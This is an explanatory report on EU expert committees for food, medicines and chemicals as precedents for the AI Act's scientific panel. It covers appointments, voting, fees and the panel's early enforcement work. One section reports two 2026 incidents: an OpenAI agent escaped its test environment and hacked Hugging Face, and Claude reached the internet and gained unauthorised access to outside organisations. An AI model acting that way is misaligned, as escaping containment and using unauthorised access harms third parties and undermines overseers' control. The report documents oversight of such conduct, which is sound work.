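# EU scientific committees on food, medicines and chemicals as precedents for expert oversight of AI

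## What are EFSA, EMA and ECHA, and how does their advice become EU law?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) are European Union agencies that give scientific advice on the safety of products. EFSA, in Parma, assesses risks in food, animal feed and pesticides. EMA, in Amsterdam, evaluates medicines, and ECHA, in Helsinki, assesses chemicals. All three work through committees of scientists, most of whom have jobs at universities, research institutes or national authorities. A committee's formal written advice is called an opinion. On most of the questions that matter to companies and the public, the opinion goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which makes the legal decision. The oldest of the three agencies has worked this way for about thirty years, so they are an obvious place to look for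 lessons on expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

| | EFSA | EMA | ECHA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Began work | 2002 | 1995 | 2007 |
| Covers | Food, feed, food additives, pesticides, genetically modified crops | Medicines for people and animals | Chemicals in industry and in consumer products |
| Main committees | A Scientific Committee and specialised scientific panels | Seven committees, among them the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) | Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) |
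| Who chooses the members | EFSA's management board, from scientists who answer an open call | For the CHMP, each member state appoints one member, and up to five co-opted experts can join them | ECHA's management board, from experts whom the member states nominate |
| Who takes the final decision | The Commission, after member states vote; national authorities then license each pesticide product | The Commission, after consulting member states | The Commission, after member states vote, on restrictions; ECHA itself on some narrower matters |

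The agencies differ most in how they recruit. EFSA's panels consist of individuals who applied. EMA's committees draw on experts made available by the national medicines authorities (EMA, *How the committees work*), so the people at a CHMP meeting are largely scientists from the national regulators. Norway and the other non-EU states of the European Economic Area also appoint one member each. The members elect their own chair, and all serve renewable three-year terms (EMA, *CHMP members*). The co-opted experts fill gaps in particular scientific fields.

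### Why the agencies advise and the Commission decides

The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, pass the EU's general laws on products. These laws leave many individual decisions to the Commission, such as whether a medicine may go on sale or a weedkiller ingredient keeps its approval. The Commission makes these decisions through implementing acts, which are binding measures that apply existing law.

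Parliament and Council could not simply have handed these decisions to the scientists. In 1958, in cases brought by the Italian steel company Meroni, the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, must supervise their use, and may not delegate wide discretion to make policy. Lawyers still disagree about how much of this Meroni doctrine survives, because in 2014 the Court upheld most of the short-selling powers that legislators had given the EU's securities-market authority.

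ECHA's power to order a company to supply more test data fits easily within the doctrine. A decision to ban a substance across 27 countries is harder to fit, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and at what cost. Governments also had a political motive for keeping scientific assessment at some distance from the people accountable for the decision, and the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s strengthened it. The arrangement has lasted. In February 2026, the final compromise text of a new medicines law, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), went to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels for their agreement. Its preamble still describes EMA's chief task as giving the EU institutions and member states the best possible scientific opinions, so that they can exercise their own powers.

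### How the member states vote

Before the Commission adopts most implementing acts, it must submit a draft to a committee of officials from the member states, a practice known as comitology. Unlike members of the agencies' scientific committees, these officials represent their governments, and they vote on the Commission's draft. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the rules. Measures that protect health, safety or the environment usually go through the examination procedure, which the European Commission describes as the most frequently used. Member states vote by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of them (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the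 Commission may not adopt it, though it can amend the text or appeal.

Quite often neither side reaches a qualified majority, and the committee delivers "no opinion". A few large governments can cause this deadlock by abstaining. If four or more states with over 35% of the EU's population abstain, the rest cannot reach the 65% needed to approve or reject a proposal.

In many fields the Commission may adopt a draft after the committee deadlocks. It normally may not if the draft concerns the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, or if a simple majority of states opposes it. In those cases, the Commission can bring an amended version back to the committee within two months or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives, votes by the same qualified majority, and must give its opinion within two months of the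 referral. A negative vote there blocks the draft, but if the appeal committee also fails to reach a qualified majority, the Commission may adopt it.

So a lasting split among governments leaves the choice with the Commission. According to the European Parliament's summary of a review of the system, the appeal committee had mainly dealt with genetically modified food and feed and with plant protection products, both fields where EFSA supplies the science. In 2018, according to figures on Parltrack, a site that republishes the Parliament's records, the committee discussed twelve drafts, all on health and consumer policy. It delivered no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted eleven. These figures show that governments often leave the Commission to decide on the most disputed products, with the agency's opinion as the main scientific document, though one year's figures cannot show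 whether the Commission was right to adopt the drafts.

The legislators restrained the Commission somewhat through the preamble to the 2011 regulation, in which it undertakes to avoid, as far as possible, going against any predominant position in the appeal committee on sensitive subjects such as food safety and consumer health. The Commission may adopt a measure immediately to prevent a significant disruption of agricultural markets, but it must repeal the measure if the appeal committee then votes against it. Some laws from before 2011 keep their own rules for cases where the first committee gives no opinion. Depending on which older procedure the law names, the Commission may adopt the draft at that point or must first take it to the appeal committee.

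### One medicine, from dossier to decision

Medicines show the sequence most clearly because the law sets a time limit for nearly every step. Suppose a company has developed a new biotechnological cancer drug. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) requires the company to get a single authorisation valid throughout the EU, rather than apply to national regulators one by one.

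The company sends EMA a fee and a dossier containing the results of its quality tests, pre-clinical studies and clinical trials. Once EMA accepts the application as valid, the CHMP has 210 days to give an opinion. Two of its members take charge of the file: a rapporteur, who leads the work and drafts the committee's text, and a co-rapporteur. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, their teams assess the evidence separately and write separate reports, which gives the committee an early check on either team's judgement. The analysis must last at least 80 days unless both rapporteurs declare that they have finished sooner. Meanwhile, two members of another EMA committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), study the company's plan for managing the drug's risks after it goes on sale.

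Other CHMP members peer-review the two reports to check that their reasoning is sound. After a joint meeting, the committee merges the reports into one and, by day 120, adopts a list of questions for the company. The company generally has up to three months to reply, which do not count towards the 210 days. The rapporteurs assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee usually has a second, shorter list of outstanding issues. The count then pauses again for about a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its case before the committee in person, and the CHMP can also call in outside specialists, practising doctors and patients. With the pauses, an assessment usually takes about a year. For medicines of major public-health interest, EMA can cut the 210 days to 150.

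By day 210 the CHMP recommends whether to authorise the medicine. It also recommends the conditions of use and the exact wording of the patient leaflet. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, they vote, and a positive recommendation needs an absolute majority, which is 17 members according to a guide for companies from RAPS, an association of regulatory-affairs professionals. EMA publishes any dissenting views and names the members who hold them.

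A company that dislikes the result has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The CHMP appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who consider only the points the company raises and the data the committee had the first time. The committee must give its second opinion, which is final, within 60 days of receiving the company's detailed grounds.

Once the scientists have finished, EMA has 15 days to send their final opinion, with its reasons, to the Commission, the member states and the company. The Commission then has 15 days to prepare a draft decision, and must attach a detailed explanation if the draft departs from the opinion. The draft goes to the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use, the comitology committee for this field, whose members have 22 days to comment in writing. In an emergency the chair can shorten this period, ordinarily to no fewer than five days. A government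 can also ask for a full meeting to discuss the draft. If a government's comments raise an important new scientific question that EMA has not addressed, the officials do not try to settle it themselves; the procedure halts and the application returns to the agency.

Once that procedure ends, the Commission has 15 days to decide. These four steps add up to 67 days, so the timeline in EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union* puts the Commission's decision at day 277. Translators use part of this time to put the product information into all the EU's official languages.

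These limits are about to change. The Parliament approved a reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026, and the EU's Official Journal published the main text on 3 December as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the paediatric research network EPTRI. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reported that the regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 but that most of it will apply only from December 2028. EMA expects the standard assessment to take 180 days instead of 210. EMA will also reduce its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and the PRAC, and give patients and health professionals more seats.

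The February compromise text shortened each of the 15-day steps after the opinion to 12 days. The Council of the European Union's text also gave the CHMP a new power to end an assessment if the data proved too poor or too immature and the company failed to fix them in time. The Commission could return an opinion to EMA "in duly justified cases", without waiting for a member state to raise a new scientific question.

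### Pesticides and chemicals

The process for pesticides has more steps. The company applies to one member state for approval of the active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or insect, and that state's authorities write the first draft of the assessment. EFSA then organises a review of the draft by experts from the other countries and publishes its conclusion. The Commission proposes to approve or refuse the substance, and the member states vote on the proposal, which can go to the appeal committee if necessary. If the substance is approved, each country's authorities still decide which products containing it farmers and gardeners may use, whereas a new medicine needs only one EU decision.

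A chemical restriction usually has no applicant. The substance is already on the market, and a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes limiting or banning some of its uses. One committee, RAC, then considers whether the risk is real and whether the restriction would reduce it, and another, SEAC, weighs the restriction's costs to society against its benefits. The Commission drafts the restriction and the member states vote on it, under an older variant of comitology in which the Parliament and the Council can each veto the result. They seldom use this veto. Across all policy fields, Parltrack records 90 measures adopted under that procedure in 2018 and one veto, by the Parliament.

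The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the work similarly. Since June 2026, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has advised the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Like the scientists on the agencies' committees, these experts come from outside the Commission and leave the decision to it, but they have no separate agency to support them.

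## What can the AI Act's scientific panel do, and what has it done so far?

Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the scientific panel and lists its tasks, most of which concern general-purpose AI models. The panel advises the AI Office on which of these models carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable models. It also helps develop benchmarks and other ways of measuring what models can do. If its members suspect that a particular model is dangerous, the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

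Advice on classification matters because a company's duties depend on how its model is classified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the panel's legal basis, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add a model below that threshold to the systemic-risk class if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. A company with a model in this class must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

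National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each country, can also ask the panel for help with their own cases and with cross-border investigations. The AI Office screens these requests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The European Commission adopted it in March 2025, after a comitology committee gave its opinion on the draft.

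### Members and national quotas

The European Commission recruits the panel through an open call, much as EFSA recruits its own panels. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, proven scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included model testing, risk assessment, the measurement of training compute, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Employees and contractors of AI providers could not apply. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Suitable applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission uses to fill vacancies.

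The regulation caps the panel at 60 members. The panel should include at least one and no more than three nationals of each of the 27 EU member states and the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. The Commission can leave a country without a seat if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

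Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, objected to these quotas while the Commission was still choosing among the applicants. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that member states had used their say over the implementing regulation to press the Commission into accepting the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to advise on the most advanced AI. He thought earlier EU expert groups had relied on generalists who knew public policy but did not work closely with the technology. He wanted the Commission to use its exception and pick leading researchers, evaluators who had tested models independently of the companies that made them, and people in their twenties and thirties who would do the work themselves.

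The Commission justifies the national spread in the regulation's preamble as a matter of fair geographical representation. The rules on helping national authorities suggest a more practical argument, though the Commission does not make it. When the AI Office decides whether to grant a national request, it must consider the need for all member states to have effective access to experts. An Estonian regulator with a difficult case may well get more help from a panel member who knows the country's language and institutions than from a better-known expert who does not.

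The quotas also give governments less influence than EMA's arrangement, in which each government appoints its own member of the CHMP. A country gets a citizen on the AI panel, but its government does not choose that person and may not instruct them.

The appointments allow a partial check on Zenner's fears. In the European Commission's list of members, 49 come from the 30 quota countries and 11 from elsewhere: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. (Zenner counted Switzerland among the quota countries, but it is outside the European Economic Area.) All 27 member states, including Malta and Cyprus, have at least one member, and Liechtenstein is the only quota country with none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three.

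So the Commission hardly used its exception but still had room for specialists. The 30 countries are guaranteed one seat each, which takes up half the panel. Up to 12 of the other seats can go to people from anywhere in the world, and the Commission filled 11 of those. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and founders of organisations that test models independently, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. These are the sort of people Zenner asked for. It is harder to tell whom the quotas kept out, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the reserve list.

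### The secretariat and the publication of advice

EFSA, EMA and ECHA support their committees with their own staff. The AI panel relies on a secretariat that the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure. The panel adopts those rules by a simple majority of its members, but the secretariat must propose and agree to them.

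The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, on the panel's recommendation. For each task, it may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair. The AI Office therefore has a good deal of control over the body that advises it. However, members can start work on an alert or another task at any time without a request, though they would be unpaid because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

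The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, along with members' names, CVs and declarations of interests. It can withhold an opinion if publication would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union", a term the regulation does not define. An opinion on whether a new model could help people attack power grids might easily fall under all three, so outsiders may be least likely to see the panel's most important advice. The regulation also does not require the secretariat to publish dissenting views, whereas EMA publishes them when CHMP members disagree.

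### How the panel would raise an alert

The panel needs different levels of support for different steps. With all 60 seats filled, the numbers are as follows.

| Step | Members who must support it | Who decides what happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a qualified alert about a model | 31 | The AI Office acts on the alert or closes it |
| Ask for a company's documents or information | 20, who authorise the rapporteur to ask | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
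| Hold a public-evidence hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Recommend a chair and vice-chair | 31 | The Commission appoints them |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat must agree |

If several panel members suspect that a newly released model can break into hospital computers with little human help, they can prepare an alert on their own initiative. Article 90 allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

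Panel members may be able to build their case from published tests and a hearing. If they need the company's internal results, a rapporteur must ask the AI Office, with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot carry out its task without the information and that the request is no wider than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once it has everything it needs. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company under Article 91. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why.

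This creates a difficulty for members who act on their own initiative. The rapporteur must be someone the Commission's side has already appointed to a task, so a group that starts work on its own seems to need the Commission's cooperation before it can ask for documents. The AI Office may then show the documents only to the rapporteur and the two contributors, for a limited time and under strict confidentiality. If an alert were based on this material, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to rely on what those three could tell them.

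The alert must name a contact point at the company and set out the facts and reasons behind the panel's suspicion. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.

At the end of that period, the AI Office either closes the alert or begins to use its powers. It can demand information from the company under Article 91 or evaluate the model under Article 92, and it may appoint panel members to do the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to take measures, including withdrawing the model from the EU market. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before using any of these powers. If it goes ahead, three panel members advise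 the Commission on the measures. The implementing regulation does not expressly oblige the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information.

The threshold of 31 is a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so absent or undecided members make it harder to issue an alert. If 45 members took part, an alert would need support from more than two-thirds of them. The CHMP also needs an absolute majority to recommend a medicine, but there the rule favours caution, because absent or undecided members make approval harder.

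The Commission defends the threshold in the preamble on the grounds that an alert can have serious consequences for a company. The panel's rules of procedure may make the threshold easier to reach. They must cover voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. Whether silence could count towards the 31 would depend on how the panel and the secretariat write those rules. Most importantly, the AI Office can investigate a company without an alert, as it did in autumn 2026.

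### The panel's work up to December 2026

The Commission opened its call for applications on 16 June 2025 and closed it on 14 September, after hundreds of people had applied. More than eight months later, on 1 June 2026, it announced the panel's 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). It also announced the members of the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes companies, civil society and academia. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair.

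The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models two months later, on 2 August. That June it had a little over 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 specialists is a large addition to a team of that size, even if the specialists work only part-time.

The panel's first urgent subject was loss of control over AI systems, after companies disclosed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The panel held a special meeting on the subject on 9 October. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what new models are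 doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that day that the Commission had already sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement.

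After the special meeting, the panel's experts supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment and to say whether any had affected the EU. It also asked what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

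The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, so the question may well have come from its members, but the Commission has not said who wrote which question.

This is the panel's clearest effect on enforcement so far, and the Commission's account of it mentions neither a vote nor an alert. The experts worked through informal contact with the AI Office. This closeness probably helped, because their questions reached the companies within weeks. It also means the public can see the subjects of the questions but cannot tell whether the AI Office rejected other questions.

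In mid-November the chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum, and the panel's leaders also discussed cooperation with the AI Board. The full panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, the first that members could attend in person. In the morning the AI Office described its enforcement work and the subjects on which it wanted scientific input, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

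- methods for evaluating models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and other socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what its first pieces of work should cover. Neither the Commission's report on that meeting nor its main page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a finished opinion or a qualified alert. The panel may have issued an alert that was not published, because the regulation's list of documents the secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but does not name alerts. But the Commission has publicised the panel's meetings and even its help with questions, so it would be a little surprising if it had left out a formal warning.

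Three groups that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, they urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those declarations. Article 92 evaluations are one way to do so, and some panel members have the right experience.

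The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

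Such a case would face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research activities. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The panel has no special authority over the scope of the exemption, which is a question for lawyers and eventually the courts, but it could advise on whether the companies' risk assessments were scientifically adequate.

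## Who does the committees' work, and who pays for it?

Checking whether an AI company's risk assessment was scientifically adequate could take an expert several weeks. Most members of the EU's scientific committees have other jobs, so either someone pays for their time or they and their employers donate it. EFSA pays individual scientists by the day and has a large staff to help them. EMA pays national medicines authorities to do the assessments, mostly with money from drug companies. ECHA has relied on national governments to lend it people and keep paying their salaries. The AI panel recruits its members much as EFSA does, but the Commission pays them for far less of their work than EFSA pays its scientists for.

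### EFSA's experts and staff

When EFSA renewed its panels and its Scientific Committee in 2024, it proposed 183 members. According to its presentation on the renewal, 73 came from universities, 70 from government or public research institutes and 26 from national risk-assessment bodies. The other 14 were retired, self-employed or in other work. More than nine in ten therefore had an employer who had to do without them while they worked for EFSA.

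Committee work can take up a large part of a member's year. According to *Experts*, EFSA's page for prospective applicants, members attend six to ten plenary meetings a year, which take ten to twenty working days. Working groups, which prepare the draft opinions, can add as many as 20 more meetings. EFSA expects members to spend about as long preparing for a meeting as attending it. If each working-group meeting lasts a day, the busiest members spend around 80 working days a year on EFSA, over a third of a normal working year. About two-thirds of the meetings take place online, which saves some travel.

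Until 2020, EFSA paid experts €385 for a day's meeting and nothing for preparation. EFSA (2019) reported that the institutes that employed the experts were mainly concerned about the time panel membership took. Because EFSA did not reimburse them fully, the institutes struggled to find resources to cover the work their scientists were leaving undone. They asked EFSA, or the EU institutions in general, for proper compensation.

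EFSA met them partway. The *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019) raised the rate to €450 from January 2020 and added a paid day of preparation for every meeting day. An expert could then earn up to €900 for a full day's meeting, a ceiling that EFSA presented to national food-safety bodies in its *75th Advisory Forum Expert Update* (2020). In a 2019 law on the transparency of food-safety assessments, legislators had called for proper financial compensation for the experts and given EFSA extra money for it. The rates may have changed since, because EFSA issued a new compensation guide on 1 January 2026.

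At the 2020 rates, a member who attends only plenary meetings earns between €9,000 and €18,000 a year, and one with the 80-day workload earns €36,000. If all 183 members worked that much, their pay would total about €6.6 million, or 4% of EFSA's annual spending. Permanent staff cost far more, at €76.2 million of EFSA's €167.0 million budget for 2026 (EFSA, 2025).

EFSA had 580 staff at the end of 2025 and spent €164.0 million that year (EFSA, 2026). The equivalent of 154 full-time employees worked on products that need approval, and another 114 worked on general scientific advice. These staff check dossiers, search the literature, analyse data and prepare much of the text that the panels discuss. The panels still have to agree on the opinion, but they seldom have to write it from scratch.

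EFSA also pays for outside help. In 2025 it spent more than €35 million on grants and contracts with national bodies, other agencies and scientific organisations, some of which carry out parts of its assessments. For smaller jobs, such as checking that a dossier is complete or extracting data from studies, it keeps a list of individual scientific advisers. It pays them a fixed €360 a day, and each can earn at most €140,000 over the five years of the scheme (EFSA, 2026), which limits an adviser to an average of about 78 days a year.

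EFSA gets almost all its money from the EU budget. It charges companies no fee for assessing their products, so its income doesn't depend on how many of them apply.

### Does EFSA have enough experts?

EFSA worried before its last recruitment round that too few people would apply, so it held a webinar, advertised on social media and in scientific journals, and extended the deadline by two weeks. People from 70 countries submitted 1,529 applications, 40% more than in the previous round (EFSA, 2024). EFSA found 1,264 of them eligible and scored each out of 100, with up to 40 points for experience of scientific assessment, 40 for scientific excellence and 20 for experience of reviewing other people's work. Of these, 797 reached the pass mark of 50, more than four for every seat.

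However, Italians, Spaniards, Greeks, Germans and French people made up 57% of the applicants, and five nationalities also made up 57% of those who passed. EFSA considers geographical balance when it appoints members, but it has no fixed quotas like the AI panel's, which prevent any five European countries from holding more than a quarter of the seats.

EFSA says that neither it nor the member states have enough capacity to assess pesticides, even though it has assigned extra short-term staff to the backlog. In 2025 the number of open questions about pesticides grew slightly, while the number about other product applications fell by almost 11%. National authorities write the first draft of each pesticide assessment, so EFSA can't clear the backlog just by hiring more staff in Parma.

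EFSA closed 610 scientific questions in 2025, close to its target of 613 and to its average since 2020. It met its deadlines for 89% of them. People still tell EFSA in surveys that they most want it to improve its speed, and it aims to cut the time it takes to finish a question by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027.

The year before, EFSA closed only 550 questions, partly because the new panels took office in July 2024 and their members needed time to learn the work. EFSA can manage a slow year like that because members now serve for five years instead of three. Members of the AI panel serve for only two years, and almost a quarter of that time had passed by the panel's November 2026 meeting. If the Commission wants experienced people on the panel, it will probably have to renew many of the appointments.

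### EMA and the national medicines authorities

EMA has much less need to persuade individual scientists to give up their time, because the national authorities assign their own employees. A CHMP rapporteur brings a team of professional assessors from their home authority, which may include a toxicologist, a statistician and a manufacturing specialist. EMA pays the authorities for this work and for the time their staff spend in its committees and working groups.

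EMA paid the national authorities €234.67 million in 2025, a third more than in 2024, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. It expects to pay them €240.4 million in 2026. That is well over EFSA's entire budget, though it also covers work on medicines already on sale, such as reviews of companies' safety reports. People who attend the meetings can claim travel, hotel and daily subsistence costs under EMA's *Rules for reimbursement of expenses for delegates attending meetings* (2026).

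Most of this money originally comes from drug companies. EMA's revenue in 2025 was €607.56 million, 21% more than the year before. The agency had budgeted for €549.3 million in fees in 2025, so companies probably supplied about nine-tenths of its income. EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) forecasts a further rise in fee income to €563.2 million, compared with €408.9 million collected in 2024.

The main reason for the jump is a new law on EMA's fees, Regulation (EU) 2024/568, which has applied since January 2025. National authorities had to be able to afford qualified assessors, and the legislators decided that companies should bear the cost. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise* reported that the deal raised the authorities' pay to cover the full cost of their work for EMA. Members of the European Parliament also secured a requirement that EMA publish any fee reductions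 it grants and a breakdown of what it pays the national authorities.

In return, companies get a system that handles many applications. EMA recommended 104 medicines for human use in 2025, 38 of them with a new active substance, according to *European Medicines Agency (EMA) 2025 annual report*, a summary by ESWI, a European group of influenza scientists.

### Do fees make an agency dependent on industry?

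Critics of this arrangement think an agency that depends on fees will come to treat companies as customers. The agency's managers want to keep their staff, and the national authorities want more assessment work because each assessment brings in money. These incentives could matter even without bribery, because an authority with a reputation for being difficult might fear getting less work.

Defenders of fees reply that a company pays to have its medicine assessed, whatever the outcome. Legislators set the fees, so EMA can't lower them for a company it likes or raise them for one it doesn't. A company that wants to sell a new biotechnological drug in the EU also can't choose another agency, and the CHMP, not the company, chooses the rapporteurs. Defenders also argue that fees are fair, because without them taxpayers would have to fund assessments of products from which companies expect to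 profit.

The reply is convincing for single decisions at EMA but weaker for pesticides, where a company seeking approval of a new active substance chooses which member state will assess it first, and that state can charge for the work. A national authority that wants the income has some reason to keep these companies happy. But removing fees would not remove suspicion of industry influence. EFSA charges no fees, and critics have accused it for years of being too close to industry, mostly because of its experts' outside ties.

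Fees also make an agency's income harder to predict. ECHA used to receive large sums from companies registering chemicals. After the last big registration deadline, in 2018, that income shrank and began to fluctuate, while legislators kept giving the agency new tasks.

### Fewer committees at EMA

Paying the national authorities properly doesn't increase the number of experienced assessors, and EMA's committees compete for the same people. A gene therapy for a rare childhood disease can involve five committees: the CHMP, the PRAC and separate committees for advanced therapies, rare-disease medicines and medicines for children. National authorities have to find members for all five.

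Under the medicines reform, only the CHMP and the PRAC will remain. This should save specialists from discussing the same product in several committees, although EMA will still need their expertise in rare diseases and in medicines for children. Assessors' workload may not ease much, because the authorities they work for will have to finish each standard assessment a month sooner. Those authorities have about two years to prepare.

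### ECHA's borrowed experts

Under the rules ECHA has followed since 2007, governments may nominate candidates for RAC and SEAC but don't have to. Many members work for national authorities, which keep paying them and must release them for committee work. Governments that send nobody still benefit from the committees' opinions, so the arrangement depends on the goodwill of those that contribute.

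In July 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law for the agency, known as the ECHA basic regulation, partly to secure enough money for the committees. The proposal would oblige every member state to nominate two candidates for RAC and two for SEAC. Governments argued about this more than any other issue concerning the committees, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note to the member states' ambassadors. Several liked the idea, but many pointed out that smaller countries had few people to choose from.

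The governments agreed that each country must nominate at least one candidate for each committee. With 27 member states, that guarantees each committee 27 candidates. The Commission's version would have guaranteed 54.

The final compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), tries to make up the difference in other ways:

- A country may nominate up to three additional candidates for each committee.
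- Nominees can have any nationality and don't have to be public servants, so a small country could put forward a foreign academic.
- ECHA must help a government find candidates if asked, and it can draw up a list of qualified people.
- The committees can co-opt members and use outside experts when they have the money.

Under the compromise, ECHA must also tell governments how much work to expect from members who are public employees. It can then pay the members or transfer part of its fee income to compensate for their work. Its management board sets the financial arrangements after a positive opinion from the Commission. These payments would bring ECHA closer to EFSA, which pays individuals, and EMA, which pays their employers. How much they help will depend on the rates, which the preamble leaves to the board.

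Other changes are meant to ease the committees' workload. The committees could adopt some opinions without discussing them in a full meeting, including opinions a working group has prepared, and ECHA's staff could do more of the technical preparation. In the version the governments agreed in December 2025, the law's first review, after two years, would consider whether to split RAC or create sub-committees. The negotiators evidently didn't expect the other measures to solve the problem permanently.

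They also gave the agency more work. Advising on exposure limits for workers, which RAC has done under an informal agreement with the Commission, would become a permanent task. The European Parliament and individual governments could also request scientific advice, although ECHA could refuse if it gave reasons.

ECHA will also take in the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety, which assesses cosmetic ingredients. That committee will keep its open call for experts and five-year terms. ECHA would then have both government nominees and openly recruited scientists, so in a few years it should be possible to compare how well the two methods fill seats.

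The Parliament's environment committee presented its position on 16 April 2026, according to the European Parliament's *European Chemicals Agency and amending regulations* (2026). The member states' ambassadors endorsed the final compromise on 22 July, but Parliament and the Council still had to hold their formal votes.

### What the AI panel's members earn

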